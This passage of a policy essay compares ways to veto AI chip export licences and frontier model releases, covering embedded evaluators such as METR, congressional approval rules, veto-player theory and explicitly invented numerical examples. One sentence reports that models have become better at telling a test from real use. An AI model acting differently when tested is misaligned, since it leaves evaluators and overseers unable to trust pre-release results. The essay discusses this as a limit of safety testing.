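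OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluator to delay publication.

METR's first results show the value and limits of this access. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An outsider without such access could hardly have found this, and a company that could veto the report might have preferred not to publish it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative,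 saying that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but readers have to take METR's conclusion largely on trust.

The comparison with bank examiners also makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. A bank can't remove its examiners, and their agency can order it to stop a dangerous practice. METR can publish a warning, but it works inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. METR's staff are more independent of the government than CAISI's, because the president can't fire them, but they are less independent of the developer.

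For any of these evaluators to hold a veto, Congress would have to make several changes:

- It would have to forbid a developer to release a model, or to begin using it internally, until the evaluator had approved it.
- The law would need a standard for passing or failing a model, since a report on its capabilities doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable.
- Access would have to be a legal right, covering internal models and records, that a developer couldn't narrow or end.
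- A public official or a court, not the developer, would have to decide what the evaluator must redact and how long it must wait to publish.
- The evaluator would need secure funding and enough staff to finish on time.

CAISI could hold the veto, but the president would then control it. Giving the veto to METR would raise a different constitutional problem, because the Supreme Court has been hostile to laws that let private parties regulate others without government supervision. In a 1940 case about coal prices, the Court allowed private boards to propose rules that a public agency could approve or reject. An AI law could work the same way, with METR testing the model and an official or judge deciding whether to block it. If an official made that decision, the president could fire them under *Slaughter*, but METR's published findings would make it harder to approve a dangerous model quietly.

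## Which errors and delays does each arrangement produce?

Anyone with a veto can err by allowing a harmful export or release, or by blocking a harmless one. Their decisions also take time, and the delay is a drawback even when the decision is right. The histories of arms sales, drugs and reactors show both errors and delays, but they don't allow a fair comparison because each authority dealt with different cases. Two invented examples are therefore used here to compare how several arrangements would handle the same cases.

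### What a second reviewer changes

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) shows how an organisation's structure affects its errors. Suppose one reviewer approves a good project with probability *p*₁ and a bad one with a lower probability, *p*₂. If two reviewers must both approve, the probabilities fall to *p*₁² and *p*₂². If approval from either is enough, they rise to *p*₁(2 − *p*₁) and *p*₂(2 − *p*₂).

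For example, an export official might approve 90 percent of harmless sales and 20 percent of harmful ones.

| Who must approve | Harmless sales approved | Harmful sales approved |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 90% | 20% |
| Both of two officials | 81% | 4% |
| Either of two officials | 99% | 36% |

If 20 of 200 applications are harmful, requiring a second approval stops about three more harmful sales and 16 more harmless ones. The second approval is worthwhile if a harmful sale does more than about five times as much damage as a harmless sale does good. This assumes the officials make mistakes independently. If both rely on the same intelligence report, the second will often repeat the first one's mistake.

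Sah and Stiglitz left out the time that extra reviews take. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, later pointed out that spending longer on a decision can make it more accurate but less valuable, and that delays probably do more harm when conditions change quickly. In a US-China Business Council survey cited in *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (Khalid, 2026), 82 percent of companies facing long waits for licences said that a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. These companies have an interest in faster licensing, and the best American AI chips are harder for Chinese suppliers to replace than many other goods. But a delay has the same effect as a refusal if the customer buys elsewhere.

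### An invented year of 200 chip licences

Suppose chipmakers apply for 200 licences in a year, with these invented assumptions:

- Twenty of the sales are harmful and 180 are harmless. BIS approves four of the harmful ones and 162 of the harmless ones.
- Members of Congress contest 30 of those 166 approvals, including three of the four harmful sales.
- Majorities in both chambers oppose two of the three harmful sales they debate and nine of the 27 harmless ones.
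- The president supports every sale that BIS approves, and Congress never has the votes to override a veto.
- If Congress has to approve sales, it passes the 136 uncontested ones in a single bill.
- An independent licensor would be more cautious than BIS, as some regulators have been. It approves 10 percent of harmful sales and 80 percent of harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Harmful sales allowed | Harmless sales blocked | Wait added to BIS's review | Senate debate |
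|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive decision | 4 | 18 | None | None |
| Disapproval by joint resolution | 4 | 18 | 30 days | Up to 300 hours |
| Approval by joint resolution | 2 | 27 | Until Congress votes | Up to 300 hours |
| Independent licensor, replacing BIS | 2 | 36 | None, if it works as fast as BIS | None |

The arms-sale rules allow 10 hours of debate on each resolution, so 30 resolutions could take 300 hours. Motions to take them all out of committee could add another 30 hours, bringing the total to about 41 eight-hour days of Senate business. In practice it would probably take much less time, because senators can combine votes. In June 2019 they passed 20 resolutions against arms sales together, according to the Congressional Research Service.

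Disapproval does worst in this example because it produces the same errors as executive decision and adds a delay and a lot of debate. A president who agreed with Congress about a sale could tell BIS to refuse it, so a resolution matters mainly when the president disagrees, and then Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

Approval allows fewer harmful sales, but only because Congress finds time to vote. If Congress passed the single bill but never reached the 30 contested sales, it would allow one harmful sale and block 45 harmless ones. Voting on every sale separately, much as the No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act would require, would be far worse. If Congress approved 20 sales a year, chosen without regard to risk, it would block about 160 of the 180 harmless sales.

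### How a threatened veto changes a proposal

The example assumes that BIS approves the same 166 sales whatever Congress thinks, but officials may change or drop a sale because they expect Congress to object. Political scientists call this anticipated reaction. *Veto Power and Legislation*, by McCarty and Poole, quotes the political scientist Herman Finer, who described the president's veto as a potential "ever-present, if unuttered, threat" to the promoters of bills.

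*Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design* (Miller, 2017) explains such threats by placing the possible outcomes on a line. In Miller's examples, Congress makes the proposal and the president decides whether to veto it. In an export sale, the roles are reversed.

Suppose the president wants to sell China 100,000 H200 chips, and China gets none if Congress blocks the sale. Each senator has a preferred number and favours the outcome closer to it. A senator who prefers 30,000 would accept 59,000, because that is 29,000 too many while selling none would be 30,000 too few, but would reject 61,000.

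If the sale needs the Senate's approval, the president has to win over the senator in the middle. If that senator prefers 30,000, the president proposes just under 60,000 and gets it, because the Senate can only accept or reject the proposal.

If Congress instead needs a joint resolution of disapproval, the president has to keep only 34 senators. The deciding vote belongs to the 34th senator, counting from the one who wants to sell the most. The president's best proposal depends on that senator's preferred number:

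| The 34th senator prefers | That senator would accept up to | The president proposes |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 chips | 120,000 | 100,000 |
| 40,000 chips | 80,000 | Just under 80,000 |
| No chips | 0 | Nothing |

In the first row, the threat of a vote changes nothing, even though most senators would rather sell no chips than 100,000. In the second, the president makes a concession, so Congress never has to block the sale. Reagan's removal of the Stingers from the 1986 Saudi sale resembles the second case, except that he removed them only after both chambers had voted against the sale.

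Cameron's *The Presidential Veto* explains vetoes partly by uncertainty about what the other side will accept. If each side knew what the other would accept, nobody would propose a sale that Congress was going to block. Between 1945 and 1992, presidents vetoed about 2 percent of the bills Congress passed, but as many as 20 percent of very important ones when different parties controlled Congress and the White House. About 45 percent of attempts to override a veto succeeded, although members probably tend to attempt overrides when they have a good chance of winning. No attempt to override a veto on an arms sale has yet succeeded.

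### Veto players

In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. He argues that change generally becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and as their views move further apart.

Whether requiring another body's agreement is good depends on the status quo, as Tsebelis (2000) points out in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*. If a chip sale needs Congress's approval, the status quo is no sale, but if Congress can only disapprove, the status quo is in effect that the sale goes ahead. Adding a body that must agree therefore makes a harmful sale less likely under an approval rule but harder to stop under a disapproval rule.

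An extra veto player makes no difference if its views lie between those of the others, in which case Tsebelis calls it "absorbed". If the president can fire the members of a licensing commission and appoint people who share the president's views, the commission won't block a sale the president wants. Under *Slaughter*, most federal commissions with a veto could be in this position, though the president might still have to wait for the Senate to confirm new members.

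The disapproval rule also lets the executive create a new status quo and then protect it. Cameron gives the example of waterboarding, an interrogation method widely regarded as torture, which the CIA had used at the president's direction. Congress passed a bill to forbid it in 2008, but President George W. Bush vetoed the bill and Congress failed to override him. BIS's chip licenses are similarly protected, since the president can veto any attempt by Congress to reverse them.

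### An invented model release

In another hypothetical case, a developer finishes a new AI model on June 1 and gives it to government testers the same day. The testers need 45 days to find out whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. A judge would need another seven days to hear a case against the release, and a licensing body would need 15 days after the tests to decide. The developer releases the model as soon as the law allows.

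| Rule | If the model is safe | If it is dangerous and runs on the developer's servers | If it is dangerous and the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day period in which officials can object | Released July 1 | Released July 1, and officials learn of the danger on July 16 | The same, but nobody can recall it |
| Court application | Released June 1 | Available until a court order on July 23 | Available from June 1, and nobody can recall it |
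| Prior licensing | Released July 31 | Never released | Never released |

The 30-day period fails here because the tests take 45 days. Officials could object on June 30 as a precaution, but if they did so whenever tests were unfinished, they would in effect run a licensing system. If the tests took only 20 days, officials could stop the dangerous model in time, and the waiting period would work as well as licensing. A legislature that sets a fixed period needs to know how long the tests take, and has to revise the period if testing takes longer.

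The court application causes no delay for a safe model, but it leaves a dangerous one available for 52 days. That may be tolerable for a model on the developer's servers, depending on what users can do with it in that time, but not for published weights.

Prior licensing works best against the dangerous model but delays the safe one by 60 days. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends seriously considering such a system, but says governments should make several preparations before applying it to frontier models.

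All three rules depend on the tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), results before release don't reliably predict a model's risks, and models have become better at telling a test from real use. If the tests missed one in five dangerous models, a licensing body that relied on them would approve those models. Under all three rules, the developer could also use the model internally from June 1 unless the law covered internal use.

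### Changing the assumptions

Suppose the president wants the sales and orders BIS to approve all 200 chip licences. Members of Congress still contest 30 sales, which now include 15 of the 20 harmful ones, and they judge them as accurately as before.

| Arrangement | Harmful sales allowed | Harmless sales blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Executive decision | 20 | 0 |
| Disapproval by joint resolution | 20 | 0 |
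| Approval by joint resolution | 10 | 5 |
| Licensor the president can't control | 2 | 36 |
| Licensor the president can control | 20 | 0 |

Disapproval again gives the same results as executive decision. This holds whatever the error rates, as long as the president's veto survives and officials ignore what Congress thinks. Executive decision now allows five times as many harmful sales because of one order. Sah argues that concentrated authority tends to produce more volatile results, since so much depends on whether one person decides well.

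If the president could declare an emergency and skip Congress for the 30 contested sales, the approval rule in the original example would allow four harmful sales and block 18 harmless ones, the same as under executive decision. The errors under the disapproval rule wouldn't change, because the president would win anyway, but Congress would lose the chance to vote before BIS issued the licences.

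In the original example, ignoring delay, approval by Congress is better than executive decision if a harmful sale does more than four and a half times as much damage as a harmless one does good. The independent licensor blocks more harmless sales, so the ratio must be above nine to justify it. Different error rates would change these figures, but a stricter rule is always easier to justify when a mistake would do more damage. This favours prior approval for publishing weights, which nobody can undo, and makes it harder to justify for a model the developer can switch off.

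*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that open-weight models trail the best models by about three months on average. If so, a 60-day review could use up two-thirds of a developer's lead over open-weight models. If a dangerous model were blocked, someone else would publish a comparable one about three months later, unless the block applied to other developers too. Those three months may still be valuable if, for instance, the model can find security flaws that software companies need time to fix.

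BIS's November 2026 rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for some American-owned customers, according to Morrison Foerster. The AI OVERWATCH Act wouldn't send most of those licences to Congress, but a broader law could. Suppose applications rose from 200 to 600 with the same share of harmful ones, and Congress still had time to debate only 30 sales and rejected the same 11. The approval rule would then reduce harmful sales from 12 to 10, whereas it halved them with 200 applications.

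### What the examples leave out

The biggest omission is disagreement about which sales are harmful. David Sacks and Chris McGuire, for instance, would sort the 200 licences very differently. If McGuire is right, every licence for China is harmful and the best arrangement is a ban. Choosing a veto holder can't settle that dispute, but it determines whose opinion counts.

Nobody has measured the error rates. A regulator can sometimes discover that it approved something harmful, but it rarely learns what would have happened had it approved something it refused. The claim that an independent licensor would be cautious is therefore a guess, and a well-funded licensor might make fewer errors of both kinds than BIS.

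Counting licences also gives small and very large orders equal weight. BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee records cited in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". If one of the four harmful licences covered 100,000 chips and the others covered 500 each, stopping the large one would matter far more than stopping the other three.

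Finally, the examples don't account for changes in companies' behaviour. Chipmakers may not apply if they expect a refusal, and a developer facing a long review may release its model in another country or keep it for internal use. The examples also omit committee holds, which have delayed more arms sales than votes have.
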